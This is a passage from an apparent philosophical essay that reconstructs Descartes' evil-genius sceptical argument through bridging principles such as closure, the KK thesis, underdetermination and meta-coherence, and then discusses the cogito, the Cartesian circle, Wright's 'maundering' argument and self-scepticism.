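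Turri's experiments also leave out the part of the sceptic's argument that gave the friend trouble. You can find out whether the car is in C8 by looking out of the window, but you can't find out by looking whether there is an evil genius. The participants were also judging other people, Maxwell and Michelle, as the friend judged Descartes from the doorway. About four in five said that a person who looks and sees a car or a jaguar knows that it is there, but Turri did not ask any of them what they knew themselves.

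## Principles that would make the second step valid

The second step is invalid as it stands. Let D be "The evil genius is deceiving me" and K be "I know that there is a fire in front of me." The sceptic has argued:

1. If D, then not K.
2. Possibly D.
3. So not K.

Concluding that I do not know there is a fire because an evil genius might be deceiving me is like concluding that I will not get home tonight because the bridge might be closed. It follows only that I *might* not know there is a fire. Hardly anyone would deny that if "might" expresses a bare possibility. If "might" means "for all I know", the sceptic is already saying that I do not know whether the evil genius is deceiving me, and must still explain why I therefore do not know there is a fire.

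The sceptic can make the argument valid by adding a bridging principle, a general claim about knowledge or evidence. Several principles could fill this role, and each has its own drawback.

### Infallibility

The simplest candidate is that knowledge excludes every possibility of error:

1. I know that there is a fire only if my grounds leave no possibility that I am wrong.
2. My grounds are how things appear to me, and things could appear this way because of the evil genius when there was no fire.
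3. So I do not know that there is a fire.

If we accept this principle, we lose far more knowledge than the sceptic's examples suggest. A juror who has heard forty honest witnesses put the suspect in Cleveland would not know that he was there, because all forty could be lying. Maitzen (2010), in *A Dilemma for Skeptics*, points out that it is not outlandish to say "I could have been mistaken about this, but I'm not, and I know it". He concludes that a merely logical possibility of deception does not threaten fallible knowledge, the only kind most of us think we have of the external world. "I know that he was in Cleveland, but possibly he wasn't" does sound wrong, but this may be because "possibly" here means "for all I know".

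An argument that relies on infallibility may well show that I lack perfect knowledge of the fire, in Descartes' sense, but not that I lack the everyday kind.

Unger (1974), in *An Argument for Skepticism*, reaches a more extreme conclusion from certainty:

1. If someone knows something, it is all right for them to be absolutely certain of it.
2. It is never all right to be absolutely certain of anything.
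3. So nobody knows anything.

Unger sets aside cases in which something other than evidence matters, such as a god who will reward us for being certain. He argues that knowledge requires certainty because it is odd to say that someone really knew it was raining but was not absolutely certain of it. He objects to certainty because, he argues, being absolutely certain means being closed to any new experience that might count against your belief. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm had described having this attitude to an ink bottle on his desk. He would count nothing as evidence that it was not there, even if his hand seemed to pass through it. Malcolm thought this attitude reasonable, but Unger finds it dogmatic, even about one plus one, since anyone absolutely certain of the answer would have to give no weight to God's saying that it was three.

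This argument does not use the evil genius, and it would also show that I do not know that I exist or how things appear to me. It is therefore little use to a sceptic who wants to say that I know about my own mind but not about the world. It also depends on a very strict standard of certainty. Unger discusses a man who goes straight to his cuff links despite his doubts. We are inclined to say that he knew where they were, and Unger has to call this loose usage. It is at least as plausible that everyday knowledge never required such certainty. I can be certain, in the ordinary sense, that I am married and still think that a missing entry in the register would be worth looking into.

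### Closure

A sceptic can accept that knowledge is fallible and argue instead from what the claim that there is a fire entails. This argument uses closure, the principle that we can extend our knowledge by deduction. *The Moral Closure Argument* gives the most widely accepted form of the principle: if you know P, P entails Q, and you come to believe Q by competently deducing it from P while still knowing P, then you know Q.

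The clause about deduction is necessary. Stroud points out that if knowing something required knowing everything that follows from it, anyone who knew the simple axioms of number theory would know every theorem. Since nobody knows every theorem, nobody would know the axioms either.

Applied to the fire, the argument is:

1. If I know that there is a fire, I can know that the evil genius is not deceiving me about it.
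2. I cannot know that the evil genius is not deceiving me about it.
3. So I do not know that there is a fire.

Closure supports the first line only if the fire's being there entails that the evil genius is not deceiving me about it. That holds if "deceiving me" means making me believe in a fire that does not exist, but not if it means producing my experience, since the evil genius could do that and also put a real fire in front of me. Similarly, in Stroud's alibi example, the witnesses may invent a story that the suspect was in Cleveland without realising that he really was there. So I cannot deduce from his being in Cleveland that the witnesses were honest, or from the fire's being there that my experience of it is genuine.

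The sceptic can avoid this by building the falsehood into the scenario. *The Moral Closure Argument* describes a "handless dupe of an evil demon", and PhilPapers' *Perception and Skepticism* describes a "handless brain in a vat". Both include "handless" because having hands then rules the scenario out. The equivalent for Descartes is a *fireless deception*, in which the evil genius makes me believe there is a fire when there is none. If there is a fire, I am not in a fireless deception, so closure applies.

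Closure is easy to accept, since we rely on it whenever we work something out from what we know, although some philosophers deny that it holds without exception. The sceptic must still show that I cannot know that I am not in a fireless deception, and closure does not establish this. Someone who is sure that they know about the fire can use the same principle to conclude that they can know they are not in such a deception. *The Default View of Perceptual Reasons* therefore calls closure a scapegoat and places the decisive move earlier, when we accept a certain view of what reasons perception gives us.

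### Knowing that one knows

Closure also fits dreams poorly, because a dream can be true. The Duke of Devonshire dreamt that he was making a speech while he was making one. To cover dreams, Stroud suggests that knowing something may require me to know the falsity of everything that I know to be incompatible with my *knowing* it, and not just with its being true. The Duke's dreaming was compatible with his making a speech but not with his knowing that he was.

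Wright (1991), in *Scepticism and Dreaming*, restates this as "Descartes' Principle": to know something, you must know that you meet every condition that you know to be necessary for knowing it. The argument then goes:

1. I know that I can know about the fire by looking only if the evil genius is not deceiving me.
2. So, by Descartes' Principle, if I know about the fire by looking, I know that the evil genius is not deceiving me.
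3. I do not know that the evil genius is not deceiving me.
4. So I do not know about the fire by looking.

This principle covers every kind of deception, whether or not there is a fire. It also supports the third line, because any test for deception would be useless unless I could already know that my experience of passing it was genuine.

Wright shows that anyone who accepts the principle must also accept that knowing something requires knowing that you know it. Write K*p* for "I know that *p*". Descartes' Principle is then:

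If K(K*p* → *q*), then K*p* → K*q*.

Now let *q* be K*p*. The conditional K*p* → K*p* is trivially true, and I can know it. The principle then gives K*p* → KK*p*, which is the KK thesis. We can apply the principle again to get KKK*p*, and so on.

If we assume closure, the KK thesis also implies Descartes' Principle. Suppose I know *p* and know that K*p* → *q*. By the KK thesis, I know that K*p*. I can then deduce *q*, and by closure I know it. So anyone who accepts closure should accept Descartes' Principle if and only if they accept the KK thesis.

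The KK thesis covers true dreams, but it has a serious drawback. If it is true, a nervous student who cannot tell whether she is remembering a date or guessing does not know the date. Maitzen also objects that someone can know they have hands without having the concept of knowledge. Wright thinks the question is whether someone who knows something is in a position to find out that they know it, so he would not count it against the thesis that a person has never formed the belief that they know. This answers the objection for people who have not thought about the matter, but not for a small child who could not think about it.

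Other critics appeal to epistemic externalism, the view that whether I know something can depend on facts I cannot check by reflection. They say I might be reliably connected to the fire without knowing that I am. Wright suspects that they apply a stricter standard to knowing that I know than to knowing about the fire. If a reliable connection is enough for me to know about the fire, perhaps it is also enough for me to know that I know. But this would not help the sceptic, because if I know that I know about the fire, I can deduce that the evil genius is not deceiving me, and the third line of the argument is false.

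### Underdetermination

Another candidate principle is about evidence. Byrne introduces it with a detective investigating the murder of Mr Boddy, who was found in the library, stabbed with a chef's knife. Colonel Mustard and Professor Plum both wanted him dead, and neither has an alibi. The only witness saw a tall man with a moustache enter the library carrying a large knife, but both suspects are tall and have moustaches. There are no fingerprints or bloodstains to help. The detective knows what the murderer looked like and what weapon he used, but not which suspect he was.

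Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, states the principle behind this verdict: if your evidence supports two incompatible propositions equally well, you do not know either of them. Byrne's version of the sceptical argument, with Descartes' fire in place of his own example of a chair, is:

1. If I know that there is a fire, I know it solely on the basis of evidence about my sensory experiences.
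2. This evidence does not favour there being a fire over a deception in which there is none.
3. So I do not know that there is a fire.

Unlike infallibility, this principle does not require my evidence to exclude every possible mistake. The detective could know that Plum was guilty if she found his fingerprints on the knife, even though someone could conceivably have forged them.

#### Dogs and twins

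Byrne rejects the claim that my knowledge of the fire rests on evidence about my experiences. To know something on the basis of evidence, he says, you must know the evidence. A detective who doesn't know that there were no fingerprints can't infer from their absence that the murderer wore gloves. A dog that sees a rabbit run behind a tree knows where the rabbit is, but there is little reason to think that it knows anything about its own experiences. So its knowledge of the rabbit doesn't rest on evidence about those experiences. Byrne concludes that we don't need such evidence either.

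The objection works well against anyone who thinks we *infer* the fire from facts about how things appear to us. It is weaker if a person's evidence can be the experiences themselves, since a dog has experiences even if it has no thoughts about them. Vogel allows for this in stating the sceptical argument, saying that experiences *or* beliefs about them support our beliefs about the world.

Vogel also gives a version that does not mention experience. Suppose Rex and Homer are twins, identical down to the last molecule, and you are looking at Homer. Rex would affect your eyes in the same way, so you cannot know by perception that the man in front of you is Homer rather than Rex. For the same reason, you cannot tell real gold from a perfect imitation just by looking. The general principle, which Vogel calls Equipollence, is that if two incompatible states of affairs would have the same effects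 on your sense organs, you do not know by perception that either of them obtains. The sceptic then adds that a fire and a suitably programmed computer could have the same effects on you.

Byrne's dog is not a counterexample to this, because a dog has sense organs. But the principle is very strong. If Homer has no twin, his sister can surely know by looking that he has come into the room, even though someone exactly like him could have existed. The original example is convincing because Rex really exists. Vogel acknowledges that many opponents of scepticism will reject Equipollence as too strong, but says that they must then give an account of knowledge that explains why it fails. The principle also fits a brain in a vat better than Descartes' victim, who may have no sense organs for the fire or the evil genius to affect.

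#### Whether the support is equal

We also need a reason to think that my evidence supports the fire and the deception equally. One possible reason is that both fit everything I experience. Smith, in *Underdetermination and Closure*, argues that this reason takes us back to infallibility. Suppose that my evidence never favours a claim over a rival that also fits my experiences, and that knowing there is a fire requires evidence that favours it over every rival. Then I can know there is a fire only if no rival fits my experiences, that is, only if my experiences guarantee that there is a fire.

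Smith gives a counterexample to this reasoning. Suppose a fair die has landed out of sight. My evidence favours the hypothesis that it shows a number from one to five over the hypothesis that it shows six, although both fit everything I have experienced. The sceptic might reply that the evil genius hypothesis entails my experiences rather than merely fitting them. Smith answers that we can make *any* rival hypothesis entail my experiences by adding a description of them to it, such as "The die shows six, and I have just had the experience of throwing it."

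The sceptic therefore has to show that the fire and the deception were equally likely to begin with, as Mustard and Plum were and one-to-five and six were not. It is not enough that my experiences would be the same in both cases. The sceptic can ask what reason I have for thinking the deception less likely, if everything I know about the world comes from how things have appeared to me. One reply, which Vogel has defended, is that ordinary objects explain my experiences better.

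Two other objections concern what the comparison leaves out. Okasha (2022), in *Scepticism, Evidential Holism, and the Logic of Demonic Deception*, argues that the usual underdetermination and closure arguments ignore the role of background beliefs. If the detective already believed that Plum had shaved off his moustache a week before the murder, the same testimony would point to Mustard. Sceptics will want to doubt these background beliefs too, but they then need to explain how to compare two hypotheses without any. Moretti, in *Global scepticism, underdetermination and metaphysical possibility*, argues that the sceptic must assume that our ability to conceive of a demon's deception is evidence that it is really possible, and suggests a reason to doubt this assumption.

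Smith also describes a version by the philosopher Heather Logue that makes the link between the two cases explicit. Adapted to the fire, it is:

1. If the evil genius were deceiving me, I would not have support that favoured there being a fire over the deception.
2. The support available to me is the same whether or not the evil genius is deceiving me.
3. So I do not have support that favours there being a fire over the deception.

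This has nearly the same structure as the sceptic's two steps. The verdict on the deceived Descartes applies to the waking one because they have the same evidence. Some philosophers deny that their evidence is the same, and say that a person who sees a fire has better evidence than one who only seems to see one.

Closure does not require such a comparison, and Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, treats the closure and underdetermination arguments as logically distinct problems. Dodd (2012), in *Evidentialism and skeptical arguments*, thinks closure gives the sceptic the better argument because its key premise is weaker. My evidence might slightly favour the fire over the deception without justifying me in believing that I am not deceived.

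### From knowledge to justification

If these arguments are only about knowledge, there is an easy reply to all of them. We can admit that we do not strictly know there is a fire and say that we are fully justified in believing it. Wright calls this the "Russellian Retreat", after the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. A sceptic cannot block this reply simply by replacing "know" with "reasonably believe". The first step would then fail, because the deceived Descartes may be perfectly reasonable in believing there is a fire.

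Wright therefore defines a standard between the two, which he calls warrant. A warranted belief must be supported by sufficient reason, and there must be no hidden flaw in how you formed it. The second condition means that someone who knew everything about how you formed the belief would have no reason to think that your holding it made it no more likely to be true. A warranted belief can be false, but a belief that comes from a dream is not warranted, however reasonable the dreamer is.

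Let R[*p*] mean that a warrant to believe *p* is available to me now, and let *p* be something I can find out now only by perceiving it, such as that there is a fire. Wright's argument has two premises:

1. Not R[I am not dreaming].
2. R[if R[*p*], then I am not dreaming].

The argument also uses two rules. By Transmission, a form of closure, if I have warrants for some claims, I can get a warrant for whatever follows from them. By Iterativity, if I have a warrant for *p*, I can get a warrant for the claim that I have one. Now suppose that R[*p*]. Then R[R[*p*]] follows by Iterativity, and R[I am not dreaming] follows by Transmission and the second premise. This contradicts the first premise, so I have no warrant for *p*, or for anything else that I can find out only by perceiving it.

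Wright thinks he can answer this argument, but he warns against doing so by objecting that the sceptic has not proved the premises. If I have no warrant to reject the premises, I have no warrant to reject the conclusion either, which is hardly more comfortable than accepting it. This makes it harder to defeat a bridging principle just by calling it unsupported.

Guillon (2018), in *The evil demon argument as based on closure plus meta-coherence*, also combines closure with a principle that links a belief to what the believer thinks about it. Meta-coherence, which Huemer defends in *The puzzle of metacoherence* (2011), is roughly the principle that if you believe something outright, you are committed to thinking that you know it. It would explain why it is so odd to say "There is a fire, but I do not know that there is", even though both parts could be true. One way to combine it with closure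 of justification is:

1. I am justified in thinking that I do not know that I am not in a fireless deception.
2. If I am justified in thinking that I do not know something, I am not justified in believing it outright. (Meta-coherence)
3. So I am not justified in believing outright that I am not in a fireless deception.
4. If I am justified in believing outright that there is a fire, I am justified in believing outright that I am not in a fireless deception. (Closure of justification)
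5. So I am not justified in believing outright that there is a fire.

Guillon considers the combination of these principles much stronger than earlier reconstructions, such as those that use infallibility or closure of knowledge, and thinks it better explains why the evil demon is troubling. It has an advantage over an argument about knowledge alone. Even if I know that I am not deceived, because my senses are reliable, I may lose my justification if I have good reason to *think* that I do not know it.

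Meta-coherence is open to dispute for the same reason. Suppose a doctor works out the right dose for a patient, and then a trusted colleague tells her, wrongly, that her tea contained a drug that impairs arithmetic. She now has reason to think she does not know the dose. Philosophers disagree about whether she is still justified in believing the answer her figures support. The principle is also much less plausible for beliefs that fall short of full conviction, since there is nothing odd about saying "I think he was in Cleveland, but I don't know." So even if the argument succeeds, I might still be justified in being very confident that there is a fire. The argument also gives no reason to accept its first line to someone who thinks they know they are not deceived.

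The table sets out what each principle needs and the reply that bears most directly on it.

| Principle | What the sceptic must assume | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility | Knowledge leaves no possibility of error | Everyday knowledge is fallible |
| Closure | I cannot know that I am not in a fireless deception | I can know this, or closure has exceptions |
| Stroud's stronger principle | Knowing requires knowing that one knows | I can know without knowing that I know |
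| Underdetermination | My evidence supports the fire and the deception equally | My evidence favours the fire, or is better when I see one |
| Meta-coherence with closure of justification | I am justified in thinking that I do not know I am not in a fireless deception | I have no good reason to think this, or could have one and still be justified |

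## Whether the doubt leaves anything to reason with

To follow any of the arguments we have just looked at, I have to reason through a few steps, and an evil genius of the wider sort could make me go wrong in those too. Descartes faces this problem when he tries to reason his way out of the doubt, and so does the sceptic, because the case for doubt is itself reasoning.

### "I exist"

At the start of the Second Meditation, Descartes compares himself to someone who has fallen into deep water and can neither stand on the bottom nor swim to the surface. He looks for one belief that the evil genius could not make false, and finds "I exist". The genius cannot trick him into thinking that he exists when he does not, because he has to exist to think anything. He also has to exist to doubt it, since doubting is a kind of thinking. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, Latin for "I think", after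 the formula "I think, therefore I am", which Descartes uses in other works but not in the *Meditations*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a small change of wording removes the certainty of "I exist". If Descartes thinks "Descartes exists", he could be wrong, because the genius may have invented the man of that name along with his life story. "I existed last Tuesday, because I remember thinking then" relies on a memory that may be false. He also can't infer that he will exist tomorrow, and he remarks that if he stopped thinking altogether he might stop existing. "I am walking, so I exist" fails because he may have no legs, but "It seems to me that I am walking, so I exist" is safe.

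This restores very little of what he doubted. He knows *that* he exists but not *what* he is, and he has learned nothing about the fire. He admits that, for all he knows, he may be the body whose existence he is doubting. Some critics think he is not entitled even to the word "I". Bertrand Russell, echoing the eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg, said that Descartes should have claimed only that there are thoughts. The encyclopedia replies that when I am in pain I am aware of more than a pain, because I am aware of it as mine. That is a good description of what pain is like, but a sceptic could accept it and still ask whether anything has the pain.

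Commentators also disagree about whether Descartes infers that he exists or just sees it. This matters because a genius that corrupts reasoning could corrupt an inference. Descartes says that he recognises his existence "by a simple intuition of the mind" rather than deducing it by a syllogism. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka compared the cogito to a performance. "I do not exist" is not a contradiction, but nobody can believe it, because the act of thinking it shows that it is false. Even so, in the Third Meditation Descartes includes his own existence among the things he finds irresistible when he considers them, but about which a powerful enough God might still have deceived him.

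### From the thinker to the fire

Descartes asks what makes "I exist" so convincing and answers that he perceives it clearly and distinctly. In the *Principles of Philosophy* he calls a perception clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from other perceptions that it contains only what is clear. He suggests as a general rule that whatever he perceives in this way is true. He cannot rely on the rule yet, because his maker may have given him a mind that goes wrong even about what seems most evident. He therefore tries to show that his maker is no deceiver, and from there to recover the world:

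1. I have an idea of a perfect being. A cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so only a perfect being, God, could be the source of this idea.
2. Deception depends on some defect, so God is not a deceiver.
3. I cannot help believing what I perceive clearly and distinctly. If such a belief were false, the fault would be God's, so these beliefs are true.
4. My sensations come to me whether I want them or not, and I am not aware of producing them. So something outside my mind causes them.
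5. God has given me a strong inclination to believe that bodies cause my sensations, and no means of discovering any other cause. If bodies did not cause them, God would be a deceiver. So bodies exist.

In the third step, Descartes also has to explain why God allows any mistakes at all, a problem he had raised in the First Meditation. He answers that the will reaches further than the understanding. When I wrongly judge that a distant tower is round, I could have waited until I saw it better, so the mistake is my own. I have no such choice about what I perceive clearly and distinctly.

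Descartes knew that the fourth step was not obvious. In the Third Meditation he points out that dreams also come to him unbidden, and that some unknown faculty of his own mind might be producing all his sensations. He later rules this out by claiming that he must be aware of everything in his mind. Few people would now accept that claim, because it leaves no room for unconscious mental processes.

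The last step has a different weakness, because the rule covers only clear and distinct perceptions, and an inclination to believe in bodies, however strong, is not one. Descartes therefore needs God to guarantee this inclination too, on the ground that I could never correct it if it were wrong, whereas I can correct my mistake about the tower by walking up to it. Even if we grant him this, he has shown only that there are bodies, not that there is a fire in front of me now.

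### Arnauld's circle

The French theologian Antoine Arnauld raised the best-known objection to this proof in the fourth set of objections to the *Meditations*. *Circle, Cartesian* (Nelson and Nolan, 2016) quotes him asking how Descartes avoids reasoning in a circle. Descartes holds that we must know God exists before we can trust our clear and distinct perceptions, but his proof of God's existence relies on those same perceptions.

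The main defence is that Descartes never uses the rule as a premise. While he is attending to a step of the proof, he cannot help accepting it, just as someone adding two and three accepts the answer without first asking whether people are reliable at arithmetic. He can doubt the step only indirectly, by turning his attention away from it and wondering whether his mind is faulty. So he accepts each premise because he finds it irresistible, without assuming that whatever he finds irresistible is true.

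Other commentators say that the doubt never reached certain truths, including the premises about God. But Descartes lists "two and three make five" among the things he can doubt, and the claim that a cause contains at least as much reality as its effect is much less obvious. It is therefore hard to see why the doubt would not extend to those premises.

The main defence is weakest when Descartes stops attending to his proof that God is no deceiver. He then remembers only that he once proved it, and he can doubt the conclusion as he can doubt a theorem whose proof he has forgotten. The British philosopher Michael Ayers asks what such a "momentary triumph over scepticism" is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Descartes to Sisyphus, who had to start again each time his boulder rolled back down the hill.

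Lex Newman, who wrote the entry, and Alan Nelson have suggested a solution. They think God's existence is meant to become self-evident with enough meditation, so that Descartes no longer needs to remember a proof. Trying to imagine that God is a deceiver would then be self-defeating, like trying to think "I do not exist". This explains why Descartes declares the doubt overcome at the end of the Fifth Meditation and not the Fourth. He says he now has the means of acquiring perfect knowledge of countless things, soon after asking what could be more self-evident than that God exists.

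This interpretation is attractive, but it helps only those who come to find God's existence self-evident, and an evil genius could presumably make something false seem self-evident. In the Second Replies, Descartes responds to a similar worry by asking why it should matter to us if something appears false to God or an angel, when we are so firmly convinced of it that we could never have a reason to doubt it. This fits his definition of perfect knowledge as a conviction that nothing could shake. The answer will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether there is really a fire, because a conviction could be unshakeable and false.

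Descartes would also lose less than it seems if he failed to escape the circle. He grants that an atheist can be "clearly aware" that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. He denies only that this awareness is perfect knowledge, because the atheist could not answer the doubt if someone raised it. So the atheist may still know the theorem in the everyday sense.

### Imploding the demon

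The sceptic has to trust reasoning to raise the doubt, just as Descartes had to trust it to remove the doubt. One quick reply to the sceptic, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that if I am dreaming, I am in no condition to work out what follows from that. But people sometimes reason well in dreams, as in Stroud's example of a man who multiplies seven by nine while dreaming about his income tax. Wright looks for a version of the reply that does not depend on how clear-headed dreamers are.

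His target is the argument about warrant, whose conclusion is that I have no warrant for anything I can find out only by perceiving it. One of its premises is that I have no warrant for thinking that I am not dreaming. This is not obvious, because my present experience fits well with everything I remember, such as making the coffee that I now seem to smell. Wright supports the premise with what he calls the Proper Execution Principle. If I find out the length of a skirting board by measuring it, my warrant for the result can be no stronger than my independent warrant for thinking that I measured it properly. Similarly, if I pinch myself to find out whether I am awake, I learn something only if I really pinched myself and did not dream it, so I would already need a warrant for thinking that I was awake. The same is true of any other test.

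Wright then describes a state worse than dreaming, which he calls *maundering*. Someone who is maundering notices nothing unusual, but is neither perceiving nor reasoning competently. A person could seem to reason without doing so if, for example, a hypnotist made her rehearse a long proof that she was unable to follow. She would think each line in the right order and with complete confidence, but she would move from one line to the next because of the hypnosis, not because she saw that it followed. Her thoughts themselves need not reveal this to her.

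Let R[*p*] mean, as before, that a warrant to believe *p* is available to me now, and let *q* be anything I can find out now only by reasoning. Wright constructs an argument just like the one about dreaming:

1. Not R[I am not maundering].
2. R[if R[*q*], then I am not maundering].
3. So not R[*q*].

The reason for the first line is the same as for dreaming, since I might merely maunder through any test for maundering. The second line follows from the definition, because someone who is maundering cannot get a warrant by reasoning. But the claim inside the brackets of the second line is itself something that I can find out only by reasoning. We can therefore put it in place of *q* in the conclusion, which gives:

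Not R[if R[*q*], then I am not maundering].

This contradicts the second line. So if I have no warrant for thinking I am not in a state that ruins reasoning, I also have no warrant for the reasoning that was supposed to make that lack of warrant alarming.

The two premises cannot both be true, and the second seems to follow from what maundering is. So the Proper Execution Principle cannot have shown that I lack a warrant for thinking that I am not maundering. The sceptic used the principle in the same way for dreaming, so it does not show that I lack a warrant for thinking that I am awake. The sceptic could retreat and say that I have no warrant for *denying* the premises about dreaming. Wright answers that the sceptic must give a reason for this too, and so must explain how I could have a warrant for thinking that I am not maundering but none for thinking that I am not dreaming. Both states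 seem perfectly normal to the person in them, and Wright thinks the sceptic is unlikely to find such an explanation.

Wright suspects that the mistake was to assume every warrant must be *earned* by carrying out some procedure. He takes from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* the idea that we are warranted in accepting some things because of their place in all our other thinking. He does not claim to have proved this, or even to have shown that I am warranted in thinking I am awake. He concludes that nobody can use a story about an undetectable impairment to take away our right to rely on our faculties.

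A sceptic might answer by keeping to the narrow evil genius, who supplies false experiences but leaves reasoning alone. Wright can then ask what entitles the sceptic to assume that reasoning is safe, since no test could show that it is. If the sceptic replies that we may trust reason without testing it, they have allowed an unearned warrant and must explain why the senses cannot have one too. The best explanation is probably that nobody can argue for or against anything without trusting reason, whereas we can imagine inquiring without the senses. But this shows only that we cannot avoid trusting reason, and it is unclear why that should give us a warrant to do so.

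### Whose assumptions they are

The sceptic can also decline to defend the argument's premises, on the grounds that they are principles we already accept. On this view the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a set of assumptions by deriving something absurd from them. If our principles lead to a contradiction as well as to scepticism, that is a further problem for us.

Wright agrees with much of this. He says there are no real sceptics to defeat, and that philosophers study these arguments because they are paradoxes, in which seemingly valid steps lead from seemingly true premises to a conclusion nobody can accept. It is easy to win a debate against someone who says there is no reason to believe anything. But if I reach that conclusion myself, pointing out that it is self-defeating "simply intensifies the embarrassment", because I still have to find out which step was wrong.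 This is why he adds his suggestion about unearned warrants.

The reply protects the sceptic's argument, but it also changes what the argument can establish. If principles I accept lead to a contradiction, at least one of them is false, but I can't tell from the contradiction which one. I might have to give up the belief that I know there is a fire or, equally, the assumption that I can't be warranted in thinking I am awake. The sceptic has a serious puzzle about our principles, but needs more to show that nobody knows anything about the world.

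### Whether anyone could know the sceptic's conclusion

Dixon, in *The Insignificance of Philosophical Skepticism*, makes a similar objection to the argument from closure. Its conclusion was that I do not know that there is a fire. Dixon turns the sceptic's method against this conclusion:

1. If I know that I do not know there is a fire, I can know that I fail to meet the conditions for knowing that there is one. (Closure)
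2. I do not know that I fail to meet those conditions.
3. So I do not know that I do not know there is a fire.

Dixon defends the second line with a scenario. Suppose my brain is built so that no simulation could fool me. If I were in a vat, every object would appear with a big red label saying it was simulated. I see no such labels, so I can tell that I am not in a vat, and when I see a fire, I know there is one. Everything would look just as it does now. The sceptic says that how things look cannot rule out the vat. Dixon says that, by the same reasoning, it cannot rule out that my brain is built this way.

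Dixon then argues that if the sceptic's argument is good, anyone who understands it and follows its steps can come to know its conclusion. In that case I both know and do not know that I do not know there is a fire. The sceptic can avoid this contradiction by saying that nobody can know the premises. But then, he says, the argument gives us no adequate reason to accept its conclusion.

The sceptic has an answer to each half of this dilemma. I could not tell just by looking that I fail to meet the conditions for knowing about the fire, but I might learn it from the sceptic's argument. Dixon objects that the sceptic may not use the conclusion to support the premises. That is true, but here the sceptic would be using the argument to answer the further question of whether I can know its conclusion. I could not find out about the vat in a similar way, because the sceptic says I have only my experience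 to go on.

The other half depends on Dixon's claim that if a deductive argument could never put anyone in a position to know its conclusion, it does not justify the conclusion either. This claim looks too strong. Suppose I have good evidence that the suspect was in Cleveland, and also good evidence that nobody knows he was. I deduce that he was in Cleveland and nobody knows it. Nobody could know this conclusion, since knowing that he was in Cleveland would make it false that nobody knows it. My evidence may still give the conclusion considerable support.

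Dixon accepts that his dilemma does not show where the sceptic's argument goes wrong, and that the argument succeeds if the sceptic wants only to show that some of our basic commitments need revising. Wright's objection is more useful because he identifies an assumption that we might give up.

### Doubting one's own mind

So far the sceptic has not extended the doubt to my own mind. I may not know that there is a fire, but I know that I seem to see one. Byrne argues that this second kind of knowledge is harder to defend. If you ask me whether I see a cat, I look for a cat. I don't examine my seeing, and it isn't clear how I could. A reader absorbed in a newspaper story about a baseball game can turn her attention to the paper and ink, but when I look at a cat, there is nothing comparable for me to notice. So my evidence that I see the cat consists of facts about my surroundings, such as that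 there is a black, furry animal in front of me.

Byrne compares this with what he calls the mindless hypothesis, that I look and behave like someone with a mind but see, think and feel nothing. The cat would be just as black and furry if this hypothesis were true, so my evidence does not seem to favour the hypothesis that I see the cat. By the sceptic's standards, then, I do not know that I see it. Byrne extends the argument to beliefs, likings and bodily feelings. I find out whether I like chocolate by tasting it, and whether I feel a twinge in my elbow by attending to the elbow.

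One objection to the mindless hypothesis is that it at least *seems* to me that I see a cat, and only a mind can have things seem to it. Byrne answers that if the hypothesis were true, nothing would seem to me at all. A subtler objection is that anyone who has evidence about a cat knows something, and so has a mind. Byrne agrees, but he argues only that I do not know the hypothesis is false. Descartes could add that nobody can consider the hypothesis without thinking, so nobody who considers it is mindless. This is correct, but it does not answer Byrne's question of how I know that I am thinking.

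Thorpe (2022), in *External world scepticism and self scepticism*, directs the sceptic's argument at the cogito. He imagines a demon who destroys the external world and then every self, including its own, after making sure that all the thoughts will carry on as before. If I know that I exist, I can know that this has not happened. But it seems that I cannot know this, so I do not know that I exist.

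The obvious reply is that someone must be thinking the thoughts. Thorpe says this begs the question, since in the scenario thoughts occur without a thinker. He points out that many Buddhists, and Lichtenberg, have believed that this is how things are. Another reply is that the word "I" always refers to whoever is thinking. But then no genuine "I" thoughts occur in the scenario, and I cannot tell by reflection alone whether I am having one now or only something that resembles one.

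Some philosophers hold that a self is just a collection of suitably connected thoughts, in which case the demon could not destroy the self and leave the thoughts. Thorpe offers them a different story, in which only a mess of random thoughts is left. For one moment, by chance, it contains exactly the thoughts that I am having now. On most versions of the theory these thoughts would not make up a self, because they have no causal connection with one another and no shared history.

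"I do not know that I exist" sounds even more clearly self-defeating than the sceptic's usual conclusion, since it could not be true of me unless I existed. Like Wright, Thorpe thinks this makes the problem worse rather than solving it. He compares the problem to the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false." Nobody can believe the resulting contradiction, but we still want to know what went wrong.

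These arguments make it harder to be a sceptic only about the external world. The argument from underdetermination assumes that my only evidence is my own experiences, and if Byrne is right, I have no better claim to know about those than about the fire. It seems more reasonable to suspect this way of arguing than to conclude that we know even less than the sceptic said, because it is harder to believe "I do not know that I exist" than to doubt any of the principles that lead to it. But Thorpe's argument is open to an objection that the argument about the fire is not. There could certainly be an experience of a fire without a fire, but it is disputable whether there could be thoughts without a thinker, and if there could not, Thorpe's argument fails.

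## Whether I can know that I am not deceived

Several of the sceptic's arguments include the claim that I do not know that the evil genius is not deceiving me. The most direct reply is that I do know this. Someone who gives this reply accepts that I can know about the fire only if I know that I am not deceived, and tries to show that I can meet this condition.

### Looking for a test

Suppose Descartes has heard that clocks never keep steady time in dreams. To find out whether he is awake, he looks at a clock, looks away and looks back, and finds that it has moved on by a few seconds, as it should. Stroud argues that Descartes could not learn that he is awake from any test of this kind. To use the test, he has to know that a steady clock is a sign of being awake. This is a fact about the world, so if he can learn about the world only when he knows he is awake, he must have known that he was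 awake before he had the test.

Even with this information, Descartes has to know that he really looked at the clock, since he could have dreamt of looking at one that kept time. He would need a second test to show that he did not dream the first, a third to show that he did not dream the second, and so on. He could therefore never know that he had carried out any of them. Tests for the evil genius fail in the same way.

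Stroud stresses that this argument depends on the condition he defended with the goldfinch and the canary: to know anything about the world through the senses, I must know that I am not dreaming. He says only that if we accept this condition, it is no use then looking for a test to show that we are awake. He does not say outright that we never know we are awake.

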